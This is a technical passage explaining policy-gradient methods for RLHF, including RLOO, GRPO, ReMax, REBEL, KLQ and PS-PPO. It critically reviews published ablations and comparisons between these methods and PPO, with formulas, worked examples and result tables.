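Linear models had learned some simpler tasks from scratch under this kind of feedback, but neural translation needed what Kreutzer and colleagues call a warm start. They first used supervised training on translated European Parliament proceedings, then used scores to adapt the model to news commentary and TED talks. This adaptation raised its BLEU score, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human reference translations, by 4.08 points on the news and 5.89 on the talks. They also found that subtracting a baseline, such as the average of all past rewards, sped up learning and improved results on new text.

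This is good evidence that one score per response can improve a competent model. It's weaker evidence about human preferences, because the researchers simulated the feedback from reference translations. Human scores would have been noisier, and the simulated ones closely matched the measure used to judge the model.

### Using the other responses as a baseline

Kreutzer and colleagues had one translation per sentence to learn from, but a reward model can score as many responses as the policy writes, which makes a better baseline possible. In *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (2019), Kool, van Hoof and Welling proposed drawing several samples for each input and comparing each one with the rest. They tested the idea on the travelling salesman problem, where a network outputs the order in which to visit 20 places and the reward depends on the length of the tour. Their method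 needed less training data to reach the same performance, and the network processed each input only once for all its samples.

The method is now known as REINFORCE leave-one-out, or RLOO. For a prompt with $K$ responses and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_K$, the advantage of response $i$ is its reward minus the mean of the others, and the gradient estimate is an average over the group:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R_j, \qquad \hat g = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} A_i\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

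A baseline that leaves out the response's own reward is independent of that response, so it adds no bias. Suppose four responses to a prompt have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, with a mean of 3.

| Reward | Mean of the other three | RLOO advantage | Distance from the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.67 | −2.67 | −2 |
| 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −1 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3 |

Each advantage is 4/3 times the distance from the group mean. In general, the other rewards add up to $K\bar R - R_i$, where $\bar R$ is the group mean, and substituting this gives

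$$A_i = \frac{K}{K-1}\,(R_i - \bar R)$$

A program can therefore compute one mean per group and rescale. Ahmadian and colleagues liken the leave-one-out mean to a value function without parameters. The mean estimates the expected reward for the prompt, as the value network does before the first token, but it uses fresh samples from the current policy. It gives no estimate for any later point in the response.

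With two responses, the advantages are $R_1 - R_2$ and $R_2 - R_1$, and the estimate simplifies to

$$\hat g = \frac{R_1 - R_2}{2}\,\big(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big)$$

The update makes the better response more probable and the worse one less probable, scaled by half the difference in reward. If the two responses open with the same words, the gradients for those words are identical and cancel, so only the tokens from the point where the responses diverge contribute to the update. In a larger group, the gradients for an opening shared by all the responses also cancel, because the advantages add up to zero. RLOO gets a little credit assignment from this comparison, although every token in a response after the split still gets the same weight.

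In the earlier example with two possible responses, A had probability 0.2 and reward 3, and B had probability 0.8 and reward 1. The derivatives of their log-probabilities were 0.8 and −0.2. If RLOO draws two samples, they are the same 68% of the time, and the update is then zero. The other 32% of the time, the update is $\frac{3-1}{2} \times (0.8 + 0.2) = 1$. The average is 0.32, which is the true gradient. The variance is 0.22, compared with 0.54 for the average of two samples without a baseline and 0.12 with the true expected reward as the baseline. Adding 10 to both rewards would leave the RLOO estimate unchanged but raise the variance without a baseline to about 13.

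The frequent zeros come from drawing the same response twice. In *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2020) developed a method that avoids duplicates and corrects for the resulting dependence between samples. They compared it with the leave-one-out estimator, whose baseline they credit to VIMCO, a 2016 method for a different kind of model. Leave-one-out did about as well when there were many possible outputs. With four samples and $10^{20}$ possible outputs, the log-variance of the gradient was 7.06 for leave-one-out and 7.05 for their method, compared with 13.81 for REINFORCE without a baseline. Long responses are rarely identical, so the more complicated method offers little benefit in language-model training.

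### Other baselines

The simplest baseline is a moving average of past rewards, which needs only one response per prompt. Williams's version gives recent rewards more weight, while Ahmadian and colleagues use an average over all of training, which lags behind an improving policy. If the mean reward rises steadily from 0 to 2, the average at the end is only 1, and a typical response still has an advantage of 1. Williams had no theoretical basis for choosing a baseline, but he reported that adapting it to recent rewards can greatly speed up learning. Without a baseline and with rewards that are never negative, some of his units stopped exploring before they found a good output.

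A baseline averaged over different prompts also adds noise, because a reward model's zero point can vary from prompt to prompt and some prompts are easier than others. Suppose one prompt's responses score 11 and 13 and another's score 1 and 3. The batch mean is 7, so the advantages are 4, 6, −6 and −4. The update makes the worse response to the first prompt more probable and the better response to the second less probable, although these errors cancel over many samples. RLOO compares each response only with others to the same prompt, so its advantages are −2, 2, −2 and 2.

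REINFORCE++, a 2025 method, allows this noise so that it can work with one response per prompt. It subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation, which keeps update sizes steady when the scale of the rewards changes. It also keeps PPO's clipping and token-level KL penalties, so it is closer to PPO without a value network than to the original 1992 REINFORCE algorithm.

ReMax, from 2023, generates a second response to the same prompt greedily, always choosing the most probable token, and uses its reward as the baseline for the sampled response. This baseline adapts to each prompt and adds no bias, but the greedy response may be better or worse than average. In the example with two responses, the greedy response is always B, so the baseline is 1 instead of the expected reward of 1.4. The variance is 0.41, nearly twice that of RLOO with two samples. Ahmadian and colleagues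 preferred RLOO because both methods generate and score two responses, but ReMax trains on only one of them.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares the responses to one prompt, as RLOO does, and also divides by their standard deviation.

| Method | Subtracts | Divides by | Responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with moving average | Mean of past rewards | Nothing | 1 |
| ReMax | Reward of the greedy response | Nothing | 1 sampled, 1 greedy |
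| RLOO | Mean of the other responses | Nothing | At least 2 |
| REINFORCE++ | Batch mean | Batch standard deviation | 1 or more |
| GRPO | Group mean | Group standard deviation | At least 2 |

### How GRPO differs from RLOO

GRPO's group mean can safely include the response's own reward, even though a baseline is not supposed to depend on the response. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage is $R_i - \bar R$, which is RLOO's multiplied by $(K-1)/K$. If every prompt has the same number of responses, this shrinks the whole gradient by a constant factor, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it.

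Dividing by the standard deviation changes what the policy learns. For rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 6, the standard deviation is 1.87 and GRPO's advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. For rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, GRPO's advantages are the same, while RLOO's are ten times smaller. GRPO therefore gives as much weight to a prompt whose rewards hardly differ as to one whose rewards differ greatly. With a reward model, a small spread may be mostly error in the scores. With pass-or-fail rewards, the division favours prompts with rare outcomes. If one response in eight passes, its advantage under GRPO is 2.65, while if half of them pass, each passing response has an advantage of 1. Under RLOO, the advantages in these two cases are 1 and 0.57.

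The other differences between GRPO and RLOO are choices that can be made separately. GRPO keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping, which have no effect on the first update after sampling. In its standard form, GRPO adds a KL penalty for each token to the loss, while RLOO subtracts the penalty for the whole response from the reward. Lambert notes that RLOO's advantages can be used with PPO's clipping, and that many recent programs for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty. With one update per batch and no KL penalty, RLOO and GRPO differ only in how they scale the advantages.

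### What the simpler method costs

RLOO avoids the memory and computation of a value network by sampling extra responses for each prompt. A batch of 512 responses therefore covers only 128 prompts if each prompt gets four responses. More responses per prompt make the baseline more precise, but with diminishing returns. The variance of the advantage is $K/(K-1)$ times what it would be with the true expected reward as the baseline, so it is twice as high for two responses, a third higher for four and a seventh higher for eight.

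The larger drawback is that REINFORCE does not distinguish good tokens from bad ones within a response. The policy can learn to drop an unnecessary sentence only because responses that contain it score lower on average. Learning this takes many samples, especially when responses are long.

When all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing. If a policy passes a test with probability $p$, the chance that $K$ independent responses all pass or all fail is

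$$p^K + (1-p)^K$$

With four responses, the chance that all succeed or all fail is 12.5% for a problem that the policy solves half the time, but 66% for one that it solves a tenth of the time. With 16 responses, the chance for the harder problem falls to 19%. If the policy solves a problem only once in a hundred attempts, all 16 responses fail 85% of the time. Easy problems waste responses too, since the chance is the same for a success rate of 90% as for 10%. If the reward includes a KL penalty, the advantages in a group that all succeeds or all fails are not quite zero, but they reflect only differences in the penalty and pull the policy back towards the reference model.

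A reward model rarely causes this problem, because its scores can take any value and two different responses almost never tie. Four equally good summaries might score 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1. RLOO's advantages would be no larger than 0.13 in either direction, so the group would have little effect. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.07 here, and gives the first and last summaries advantages of −1.41 and 1.41.

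## Which parts of PPO matter: the 2024 ablations

Ahmadian and colleagues tested their argument with ablations, removing parts of PPO one at a time and tracking the reward. They also trained the same models with PPO, REINFORCE and several alternatives, and had GPT-4 judge the responses. They concluded that PPO "is not the right tool" for RLHF. The experiments are good evidence against the common practice of setting PPO's $\lambda$ below 1, but much weaker evidence against the value network itself. The largest gap between methods comes from a PPO run that appears to have trained poorly.

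### Models, data and judge

The experiments covered three settings. One used the Reddit summarisation task of Stiennon and colleagues and the same 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model as Huang and colleagues. The other two used Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data, which contained about 112,000 human comparisons between pairs of replies from an AI assistant. One of these used Pythia and the other used Meta's Llama-7B.

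Within each setting, all methods started from the same supervised model, and every method that needed a reward model used the same one, so differences in the results come from the algorithms and how they were configured. For each method, the researchers took the checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) with the highest reward on test prompts. GPT-4 then compared that checkpoint's responses to 1,000 test prompts with the reference summary for each Reddit post or the human-preferred reply for each dialogue.

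### Lower λ, lower reward

To test the effect of $\lambda$, Ahmadian and colleagues trained Llama with PPO on the dialogue data, setting $\lambda$ to 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0. The reward fell with each reduction. In these runs, the bias from replacing part of the actual reward with the value network's predictions outweighed any benefit from lower noise.

It is less clear why the predictions were such a poor substitute. If the program also used the lower $\lambda$ to compute the value network's training targets, as many do, the network learned about the final reward more slowly, and the ablation doesn't separate this effect from that of using a lower $\lambda$ in the advantage estimates. Yuan and colleagues, who pretrained their value network, got better results with $\lambda$ below 1, though on far longer responses.

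Ahmadian and colleagues say that the noise at $\lambda = 1$ did little harm because the supervised model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. After the first token of a response, their supervised Llama model put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and more than 90% on the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000.

This confidence only roughly halves the average squared length of a token's gradient, $1 - \sum_v p_v^2$, which is almost 1 for an untrained policy. If the largest probability is $p_{\max}$, the sum of squares lies between $p_{\max}^2$ and $p_{\max}$. With $p_{\max}$ averaging 0.6, the average squared length is therefore between 0.40 and 0.64. The paper does not report the variance of the gradient itself, so its evidence on noise is indirect.

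### Clipping had almost nothing to do

The clipping ablation also used Llama on dialogue. Turning off clipping for both the policy and the value network made no meaningful difference to the reward and, if anything, helped slightly. The researchers then removed the probability ratio as well, with $\lambda = 1$, which turns PPO's loss into that of the vanilla policy gradient. Across all three settings, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average.

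The training settings left little need for clipping. Every method took two gradient steps per batch of responses, with a learning rate of one millionth. The probability ratio is 1 at the first step, so all the clipping must have happened at the second, where it could have affected up to 10% of the loss. In the Pythia runs, the program split each batch of 512 responses into two steps of 256, so it used each response only once.

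The ablation shows that a developer who takes two small steps per batch can leave out clipping. It does not show whether more steps per batch, as in the four passes Stiennon and colleagues used, would be safe without clipping, or whether the extra steps would let PPO learn as much from fewer responses. It also doesn't cover asynchronous training, in which the responses come from an older policy.

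### From PPO to RLOO in three changes

The vanilla policy gradient drops PPO's bootstrapping and clipping and uses the value network only as a baseline. In these experiments, REINFORCE used the moving average of past rewards as its baseline, and RLOO used the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred each method's response.

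| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, two responses | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO with four responses beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points. Each lead is the sum of three changes:

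| Change | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove bootstrapping and clipping | 2.8 | 7.2 | 20.3 |
| Remove the value network | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Use four responses per prompt and compare them | 7.2 | 5.8 | 8.8 |

Removing bootstrapping and clipping leaves the value network in place, now as a baseline, so this gain is no argument for saving its memory. Because the ablation found clipping harmless, most of the gain presumably comes from the end of bootstrapping. (The paper's introduction gives the range of these gains as 3.2 to 20.3 points, but its own win rates give 2.8 as the minimum.)

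Only the comparison between the vanilla policy gradient and REINFORCE tests the effect of removing the value network, and it doesn't fully isolate that effect because REINFORCE also stops assigning the KL penalty token by token. The differences in win rate are too small to distinguish from chance. With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 2 points. On summaries, the 95% interval for REINFORCE's lead runs from about −4 to +4 points, so the value network could still raise the win rate by several points.

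Training runs also vary, and the win rates have no error bars to show by how much. On Pythia dialogue, RLOO did 3.9 points worse with four responses than with two, although the extra responses should have helped. A difference of a few points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Still, a second network with billions of parameters did not perform detectably better than a single running average, which is a reason to drop it. Two other measurements from the Llama runs favour REINFORCE. Its perplexity on human-preferred test responses was 27.2, against 39.0 for the vanilla policy gradient. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability a model gives each token, so lower is better. The rewards of its responses also had a lower variance, 2.7 against 3.7.

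### More responses or a better baseline

Two things could explain why RLOO outperforms REINFORCE with a moving average. RLOO compares responses to the same prompt, which removes noise from differences between prompts, and it trains on more responses. At the same number of training steps, RLOO with four responses per prompt generated twice as many as RLOO with two, while REINFORCE and PPO normally generate one per prompt.

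Ahmadian and colleagues did not run REINFORCE with four responses per prompt and the old baseline, which would have separated the effect of more responses from the effect of comparing responses to the same prompt. Averaged over the three settings, the win rate rose from 54.6% for REINFORCE to 61.3% for RLOO with two responses, but only to 61.9% with four. If the number of responses were the main cause, going from two to four should have helped more. The comparison within each prompt therefore probably accounts for much of the gain.

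The vanilla policy gradient did no better than REINFORCE with a moving average, even though it had a value network. A value network also predicts a different reward for each prompt, so it should have captured some of the same benefit. The network most likely predicted rewards poorly, although the paper does not report how accurate it was.

Generating extra responses also takes computing time, so a fair comparison would give each method the same computing budget. Ahmadian and colleagues instead matched the number of steps. PPO could use the time RLOO spends generating extra responses to train on more prompts, while RLOO saves the memory and computation of the value network. Extra responses cannot explain all of PPO's deficit, because REINFORCE with one response per prompt also beat PPO, by 3.1, 8.7 and 23.3 points.

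### Sixteen-token answers

PPO did unusually badly on Llama dialogue, with a win rate of 32%, while every other method's was above 52%. The comparison also included two methods that do not use a policy gradient. RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning) generates several responses, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains on it as though it were a human-written example. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the policy directly on the human comparisons, without a reward model or new responses.

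PPO's responses were also much shorter than the others:

| Method | Average tokens | Win rate, Llama dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 32.0 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 39.1 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 47.2 | 55.3 |
| RAFT, two responses | 52.8 | 58.4 |
| RLOO, two responses | 58.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, four responses | 60.6 | 64.1 |
| RAFT, four responses | 62.4 | 63.3 |
| DPO | 104.4 | 61.9 |

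The win rate rises with every increase in length up to about 60 tokens. On a test prompt about why it hurts to stretch too hard, the PPO model's whole answer was "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model, trained with four responses per prompt, also mentioned muscle strain and inflammation and advised stretching gradually.

GPT-4 was told to judge dialogue responses only on helpfulness, which put one-sentence answers at a disadvantage. For summaries it was told to consider precision and concision, and there PPO came much closer to the other methods. Some of the extra length in dialogue is probably useful, since the advice about stretching is relevant. But the paper does not compare responses of similar length, which Huang and colleagues did for summaries, so we can't tell how much of the 32-point gap is due to length alone.

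A value network copied from the reward model could explain PPO's short responses, as it did for Yuan and colleagues. The vanilla policy gradient does not bootstrap from the value network, and its responses were more than twice as long as PPO's, which fits this explanation. But Ahmadian and colleagues do not say how they initialised the value network or whether they trained it before the policy. If this was the cause, bootstrapping did shorten the responses, but developers could have avoided the problem by training the value network first.

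### Was the PPO baseline fair?

Every method used a learning rate of one millionth. The researchers had also tried a rate ten times as high for PPO and the vanilla policy gradient, and rates ten and twenty times as high for RLOO and RAFT. The extra trial gave RLOO no advantage, because the lowest rate worked best. Since no lower rate was tried, one might have worked better for either PPO or RLOO. The KL coefficient was also the same for all methods, at 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for dialogue.

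The bigger uncertainty is which value of $\lambda$ PPO used in the win-rate comparison. The paper does not report it, but it was probably below 1. If it had been 1, PPO would have differed from the vanilla policy gradient mainly in having clipping and the probability ratio. Removing these made little difference in the ablation, so they could not explain a 20-point gap on the same model and data.

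If $\lambda$ was below 1, the paper's own ablation had already found a better setting for PPO. PPO allows $\lambda = 1$, and Kazemnejad and colleagues ran it that way. PPO should then perform about as well as the vanilla policy gradient, and RLOO would lead by 7.5 points on summaries, 7.3 on Pythia dialogue and 11.8 on Llama dialogue. Its lead on Llama would shrink to about a third of its size, and part of RLOO's lead might still come from generating more responses.

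In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, the paper's first author, Arash Ahmadian, said that PPO's advantage estimate reduces to REINFORCE with a learned baseline with the right setting, and that this version performed best. The dispute is therefore partly about names, because what the paper calls "vanilla policy gradient" is close to what another developer would call well-tuned PPO with few steps per batch. Ahmadian also said he had expected REINFORCE to outperform PPO, but not "by this much". He did not discuss whether better tuning would have narrowed the gap.

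The reproduction by Huang and colleagues is another reason to doubt that 67.6% is the best PPO can do on summaries. Their PPO policy of the same size had a win rate of nearly 80%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because one study used GPT-3.5 as the judge and the other used GPT-4, and the reward models and training lengths also differed. *Putting RL back in RLHF* (2024), which announced Hugging Face's own RLOO program, made the more modest claim that RLOO "performs competitively to PPO" in win rates judged by GPT-4.

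### Noisy rewards and missing human judges

Ahmadian and colleagues also describe RLOO as relatively robust to errors in the reward, but they tested this only against RAFT. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 to each score and tracked the original reward. The noise lowered that reward for both methods, and by far more for RAFT at the two higher noise levels.

The difference follows from how each method uses the scores. If one of two responses is 2 points better, noise with a standard deviation of 1 makes RAFT choose the wrong one 8% of the time. At a standard deviation of 5, RAFT chooses wrong 39% of the time and trains on the worse response at full weight. RLOO often misranks the responses too, but because the noise averages zero and doesn't depend on the response, it increases the variance of RLOO's gradient without changing the average. PPO at $\lambda = 1$ would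 have the same property, but nobody tested it here.

RAFT was also more sensitive to the KL penalty than RLOO. When the researchers raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to between 0.25 and 1 on Pythia dialogue, RAFT got lower reward than RLOO and still moved further from the reference model.

A real reward model's errors are not random in this way. For example, it may consistently overrate long answers, and a policy can learn to exploit that. Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study over-optimisation, where the reward keeps rising while people like the responses less. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward does not protect against this.

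GPT-4's win rates provide a partial check on the reward scores, because GPT-4 had no role in training the reward model. The methods with higher rewards generally had higher win rates too, so their gains did not come only from errors in the reward model. But GPT-4 and the reward model could both favor longer answers, and no people judged the responses.

The results also apply only to tasks with one score per response. In the TalkRL interview, Ahmadian said that treating the response as a single action would probably do worse on code or mathematics, where a program can reward individual lines or steps. He suggested the vanilla policy gradient for such tasks.

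## Later comparisons and what developers use

Later results suggest that most of the 10-point lead that Ahmadian and colleagues reported for RLOO on Reddit summaries came from a weak PPO run. Hugging Face trained an RLOO policy on the same task with the same 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name, which compares two responses to a prompt and has no value network. The table gives win rates against the summaries that the original posters wrote.

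| Method | Trained by | Responses per prompt | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ahmadian and colleagues | 1 | GPT-4 | 67.6% |
| PPO | Huang and colleagues | 1 | GPT-3.5 | 77.6% |
| RLOO | Ahmadian and colleagues | 2 | GPT-4 | 74.2% |
| RLOO | Ahmadian and colleagues | 4 | GPT-4 | 77.9% |
| RLOO | Hugging Face | 2 | GPT-4 | 78.7% |
| REBEL | Gao and colleagues | 2 | GPT-4 | 78.1% |

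Huang and colleagues' PPO run scored within about a point of the best runs without a value network. The closest match is Hugging Face's RLOO run, which started from the same supervised model and used the same reward model. But different models judged the two runs, and GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores for the same summaries could easily differ by several points, so the table can't show which algorithm is better.

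The two RLOO runs with two responses per prompt are 4.5 points apart, although they use the same base model and judge. Differences in the supervised model, the reward model and the settings can evidently matter as much as many of the reported differences between algorithms.

### REBEL against PPO

At smaller sizes, Gao and colleagues trained both PPO and REBEL themselves. REBEL samples two responses $y$ and $y'$ to a prompt and reduces the squared error

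$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)}\right] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big]\right)^2$$

The idea comes from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective, with the sampling policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ in place of the reference model. That solution multiplies the odds between two responses with rewards $r$ and $r'$ by $e^{\eta(r - r')}$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If the rewards differ by 2 and $\eta = 0.1$, the odds should rise by a factor of $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. If they rise further than that, the squared error pulls them back, whereas PPO's clipping only stops pushing them further.

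At the first update after sampling, both log-ratios are zero, and REBEL's gradient points in the same direction as RLOO's with two responses. The two methods differ only from the second update onwards, so REBEL's results are also indirect evidence about REINFORCE-style methods.

The test used Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, each with a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 judged summaries of 600 posts, and the figures are averages over three training runs.

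| | PPO, 1.4B | REBEL, 1.4B | PPO, 2.8B | REBEL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 51.7% | 55.1% | 67.4% | 70.2% |
| Reward model's score | 1.74 | 1.84 | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| KL divergence from supervised model | 29.3 | 32.6 | 27.2 | 29.0 |

REBEL's win rates were 3.4 and 2.8 points higher than PPO's. These differences are a little over twice the standard deviation between runs, so they are probably real, but they are small compared with the 27 and 39 points PPO gained over the supervised models. REBEL's policies also moved further from the supervised model, which makes a higher score easier to reach, so a PPO run with a weaker KL penalty might have closed some of the gap. The paper gives no win rates for REINFORCE or RLOO at these two model sizes.

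### Memory and speed

The case for dropping the value network is much clearer on memory and speed. Hugging Face reports that RLOO needed 50–70% less GPU memory than PPO and ran twice as fast with a 1-billion-parameter model and up to three times as fast with a 6.9-billion-parameter model. Parameters and optimiser data alone account for a 44% memory saving when all the models are the same size. The rest presumably comes from other data, such as activations.

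Generating more responses per prompt can cancel the gain in speed. Gao and colleagues measured time and peak memory for 2.8-billion-parameter models over 100 batches of 512 prompts. RLOO with two responses per prompt used about as much time and memory as REBEL, and both used less than PPO. RLOO with four responses was slower than REBEL and needed more memory. But the number of prompts per batch was fixed, so RLOO with four responses generated 2,048 responses per batch. If the number of responses had been fixed instead, it would have generated no more than PPO and trained one fewer network.

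When responses run to thousands of tokens, generating them takes most of the training time, and removing the value network doesn't speed up that step.

Hugging Face also found a numerical problem that affects RLOO more than PPO. Its trainer computes RLOO's gradient through PPO's clipped loss, with one probability ratio for the whole response. This ratio should be exactly 1 at the first update. But with bf16, a 16-bit number format, token probabilities differed slightly between generation and training, so clipping removed the gradient for about 3% of the data in PPO and 20–40% in RLOO.

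A simple calculation gives roughly this figure for RLOO. In Hugging Face's example, the token ratios have a standard deviation of 0.05. If these errors are independent, the log-ratio of a 50-token response has a standard deviation of $0.05 \times \sqrt{50}$, or 0.35. The ratio then falls outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2 more than half the time. Clipping removes the gradient only when the ratio is above this range and the advantage is positive, or below it and the advantage is negative, so about 28% of responses lose their gradient.

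(The example itself exaggerates the problem. It gives one response a ratio of 12.19, but one of the two sums behind that number includes a tenth token that the other leaves out. Over the nine tokens they share, the ratio is about 0.98.)

If the published RLOO runs had this fault, they reached 78.7% while discarding at least a fifth of their data. A developer who takes one step per batch can avoid the problem by leaving out the ratio.

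### A different way to learn token values

The studies above compare PPO with methods that give a whole response one advantage. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, kept the token-level view and changed how the policy learns from it. Their method, KLQ, predicts the value of each possible next token, not just the value of the text so far. It builds this prediction from the policy:

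$$Q(s_t, y_t) = V(s_t) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

This relation holds exactly for the best policy under a KL penalty, and KLQ imposes it throughout training. With $\beta = 0.05$, a token that is twice as probable under the policy as under the reference model has a value 0.035 above $V(s_t)$.

Training reduces the squared error between $Q$ and a target that mixes observed rewards and later predictions, as GAE does. If a token turns out better than predicted, the update can raise $V$, the token's probability, or both. The method uses no separate policy loss and no clipping.

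Brown and colleagues prove that these updates match those of a modified PPO, which replaces clipping with a KL penalty for moving away from the sampling policy. The penalty's coefficient is $\beta(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the share of the estimated error that the target corrects. They used $\alpha = 1$ in every experiment, which makes the coefficient zero, so in theory their runs correspond to a version of PPO that keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model but doesn't limit the size of each step.

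In one comparison, researchers trained Pythia-1B on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, generating one response per prompt. The reward models were small: a 1-billion-parameter Pythia for summaries and GPT-2 Large for dialogue. Both methods used the default settings of Hugging Face's PPO program, which earlier developers had chosen for PPO.

KLQ and PPO reached similar rewards, took similar amounts of time, and had similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. But GPT-4o mini, acting as judge, preferred KLQ's responses on both datasets at every KL coefficient tested. The comparison used only 32 prompts per dataset, with each pair of responses judged in both orders. If the judge had no true preference, a win rate over 32 prompts would have a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The results at different coefficients also share the same prompts,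 so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across separate sets of prompts would be.

The firmer result is that KLQ matches PPO's reward, which fits the 2024 finding that clipping has little effect in short runs. KLQ still needs value predictions, so its results don't show whether PPO could do without them. In an early test, Brown and colleagues found some benefit from bootstrapping in KLQ, whereas Ahmadian and colleagues had found that bootstrapping lowered PPO's reward.

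### Updating on part of each response

Even without a value network, updating the policy takes a lot of computation. *PS-PPO* (Hwang and Kim, 2026) reduces this by training on only the beginning of each response. The policy still writes the full response and the reward model scores it, but the method then picks a random cutoff and computes the gradient only for the tokens before it. A language model reads from left to right, so it can process these tokens without the text that follows.

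On its own, a random cutoff would give too little weight to the ends of responses. The method corrects for this by dividing each token's gradient by the probability of keeping that token. If the cutoff falls beyond token 200 in a quarter of the draws, token 200 gets four times its normal weight when it is included. The average update is then the same as for the full response, but the variance is higher. To limit the variance, the method is more likely to keep tokens with large gradients and tokens at which the final reward is still uncertain.

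PS-PPO keeps PPO's clipping but computes its advantages from a group of responses, as GRPO does, so it has no value network despite its name. Hwang and Kim tested it mainly on mathematics. They also tested it on prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data, with a reward model built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The table gives the average reward after training. Dr. GRPO is GRPO without the division by the standard deviation.

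| Method | Qwen2.5, 3B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.08 | 4.71 |
| RLOO | 4.89 | 5.94 |
| GRPO | 5.29 | 6.36 |
| Dr. GRPO | 5.61 | 6.82 |
| PS-PPO | 6.02 | 7.00 |
| DAPO | 6.18 | 7.12 |

PS-PPO came close to DAPO's reward with much less training time and memory. On the group of text tasks that included this one, training took 3.2 hours instead of 7.3 with the Qwen model and 4.4 instead of 11.3 with the Llama model. Peak memory was about 40% lower for both.

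RLOO's low rank in this table is weak evidence that its baseline is worse. For groups of equal size, Dr. GRPO's advantages are RLOO's multiplied by a constant, yet Dr. GRPO scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher. The difference must come from something else in the two programs, such as clipping or how they average over tokens.

The test also reports only the score that every method was trained to raise. No judge compared the responses, and the results include neither the KL divergence nor a PPO run with a value network. A method at the top of the table may have produced better responses or may have exploited the reward model more.

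PS-PPO's estimate of uncertainty may hardly have worked in this test. It needs pass-or-fail outcomes, so the program turns each score $r$ into a pass with probability $\sigma(r)$. That probability is already 98% at a score of 4 and 99.8% at 6. With nearly every response counted as a pass, the estimate can't identify where in a response the outcome was decided. The savings probably came more from shortening the updates than from choosing the cutoffs well.

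### The algorithm beside the data

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared PPO with DPO and found that changing the data affected results far more than changing the algorithm. They started from TÜLU 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, and averaged scores over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They did not test REINFORCE.

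| Change | Effect on average score |
|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, averaged over five datasets | +0.7 |
| 13- to 70-billion-parameter reward model, with PPO | 62.2 to 62.8 |

The range for data depends partly on the choice of datasets. The two lowest averages came from training on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare models, which badly hurt the safety scores. But with PPO alone, averages across the five datasets still ranged from 55.9 to 62.2.

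Some differences between PPO and DPO were larger than the average. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Its 2.3-point advantage in safety came entirely from one of the two Chatbot Arena datasets, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On Anthropic's human comparisons, the averages were almost the same, 57.9 for PPO and 57.8 for DPO. The highest scores in this study came from training on UltraFeedback, whose preferences were generated by a language model rather than by people.

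A better reward model improved the policy surprisingly little. When Ivison and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, the larger one raised scores on a subset of the benchmarks by 10.3 points and the smaller one by 5.8. After PPO, the larger reward model improved scores by only 0.6 points more than the smaller one, mostly in grade-school mathematics.

Ivison and colleagues expect their findings about data and reward models to carry over to REINFORCE, which also depends on a reward model and on responses generated during training. This is plausible but untested. If the gap between PPO and RLOO is as small as the summarisation results suggest, a developer with limited time would probably gain more from improving the preference data than from choosing between the two algorithms.

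### What developers report using

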